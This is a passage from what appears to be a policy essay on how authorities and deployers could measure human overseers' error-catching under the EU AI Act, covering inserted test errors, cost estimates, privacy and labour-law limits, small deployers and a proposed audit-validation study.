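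Collecting a hundred natural errors therefore takes about 100 working days, or nearly five months, which leaves little margin if the deployer deletes its logs after six months. Somebody would also have to recheck all 10,000 cases to find those errors, which would take 667 hours at 4 minutes per case.

Inserting five test errors a day gives 100 errors in 20 working days, and reviewing them takes less than seven hours in total. But errors then make up almost 6% of the reviewer's cases instead of 1%, and people find more errors when errors are common, so the test will probably overstate the share of errors the reviewer normally catches. Inserting one error a day distorts the work less but takes 100 working days.

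Small tests are also easy to exploit. A reviewer who catches only half of all errors has about a 5% chance of scoring at least 8 out of 10. If the deployer ran the test five times and submitted the best result, that chance would rise to about 25%. An authority should therefore ask for every result, including any from tests the deployer abandoned.

### Whether measurement becomes surveillance

A company that times each decision, counts overrides and plants false cases could also use that data to pressure employees into working faster, or to dismiss the slowest. Overseers who fear this may flag too many cases to pass the tests, or spend their effort guessing which ones were planted.

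The AI Act does not give employers general permission to collect such data. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act leaves the GDPR in force, with narrow exceptions. Under the GDPR, an employer needs a legal basis for collecting data about staff, may collect only what is necessary for a stated purpose, and may keep it only as long as that purpose requires. Recording how long decisions take, to check whether the caseload is reasonable, is much easier to justify than recording a recruiter's screen all day. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six-month minimum for logs as a baseline for retention. A company would need a separate reason to keep named employees' timings for years.

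Labour law adds further limits. The European Commission notes that deployers must inform affected workers and their representatives when they use a high-risk system in the workplace. EU rules on screen work already prohibit secret checks on employees' performance. In Germany, works councils have a say when employers introduce technology that can monitor staff.

Monitoring fatigue is harder to reconcile with workers' privacy. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* points out that the AI Act prohibits some systems that infer emotions but allows systems that infer physical states such as fatigue. Fatigue can result from a bad night's sleep or be a symptom of depression, and a camera that detects drooping eyelids cannot distinguish between the two. An employer could collect health information without meaning to.

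Measuring teams instead of individuals gives more precise results. If ten recruiters each see ten test errors and together catch 80 of the 100, the company has a fairly precise figure for the team, but each recruiter's score is far too uncertain to justify a bonus or a warning. The company could report only the team's result to the authority and keep individual scores out of pay and discipline. A team average can hide someone who approves everything, so a supervisor should still follow up very low individual scores, starting with that person's workload and training.

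### What small deployers could afford

Small companies have more reason to object to the burden of testing. If a lender's only credit officer checks 30 files a day and 1% of them are wrong, the officer would need about 333 working days to encounter 100 naturally occurring errors. Few such lenders employ anyone who can design an experiment. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that uncertainty about compliance could discourage small businesses from using AI at all.

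At eight minutes per file, testing the officer on 100 inserted errors would take about 13 hours, which could be spread over a year. Preparing realistic files would take more work, but every lender that uses the same software could share them. The provider knows the system's weaknesses and could supply the files, but it would have a commercial reason to make the errors easy to spot, so a regulator or trade association could review the files first.

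Small lenders could also pool their results. If 50 of them each inserted ten errors, the 500 results would be enough to show whether small lenders in general can oversee the software. They would not show whether a particular lender does it well, so an authority checking one lender might have to settle for a short test, a look at the logs and a check that the officer has enough time for each file.

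Sharma suggests that companies with few resources first list their AI systems, then record why each is or is not high-risk, then name the overseers for the riskiest uses, and finally check that logging and escalation work. This is a manageable start, but it produces mostly paperwork, so a regulator that checked only these steps would not know whether anyone catches errors.

The objection is weak for larger deployers. The bank spends 80 hours a day reviewing flagged transactions if it staffs the work properly, and 100 test cases at 4 minutes each would add less than seven hours a year.

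### Comparing audits with results

Researchers could test whether cheap checks, such as checklist ratings, review times and override rates, predict how well human overseers perform. Inspectors would rate perhaps 100 deployers with a checklist. A separate team, unaware of the ratings, would insert about 100 realistic errors at each deployer over several months and count how many the overseers caught and how many correct outputs they overturned.

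The Commission could try this on a small scale. It is recruiting deployers to test the draft impact assessment on one of their own systems, and it could ask some of them to insert test errors as well.

If deployers with good checklist ratings also caught more errors, authorities could rely mainly on inspections, and a flexible duty would be enforceable at a reasonable cost. If the logs predicted performance but the ratings did not, the law should specify what overseers' logs must contain, and authorities could test only deployers whose logs showed suspicious patterns. If neither predicted performance, authorities would have to require tests with inserted errors wherever a missed error could do serious harm. For other uses, limits on caseload and hours would be easier to defend.
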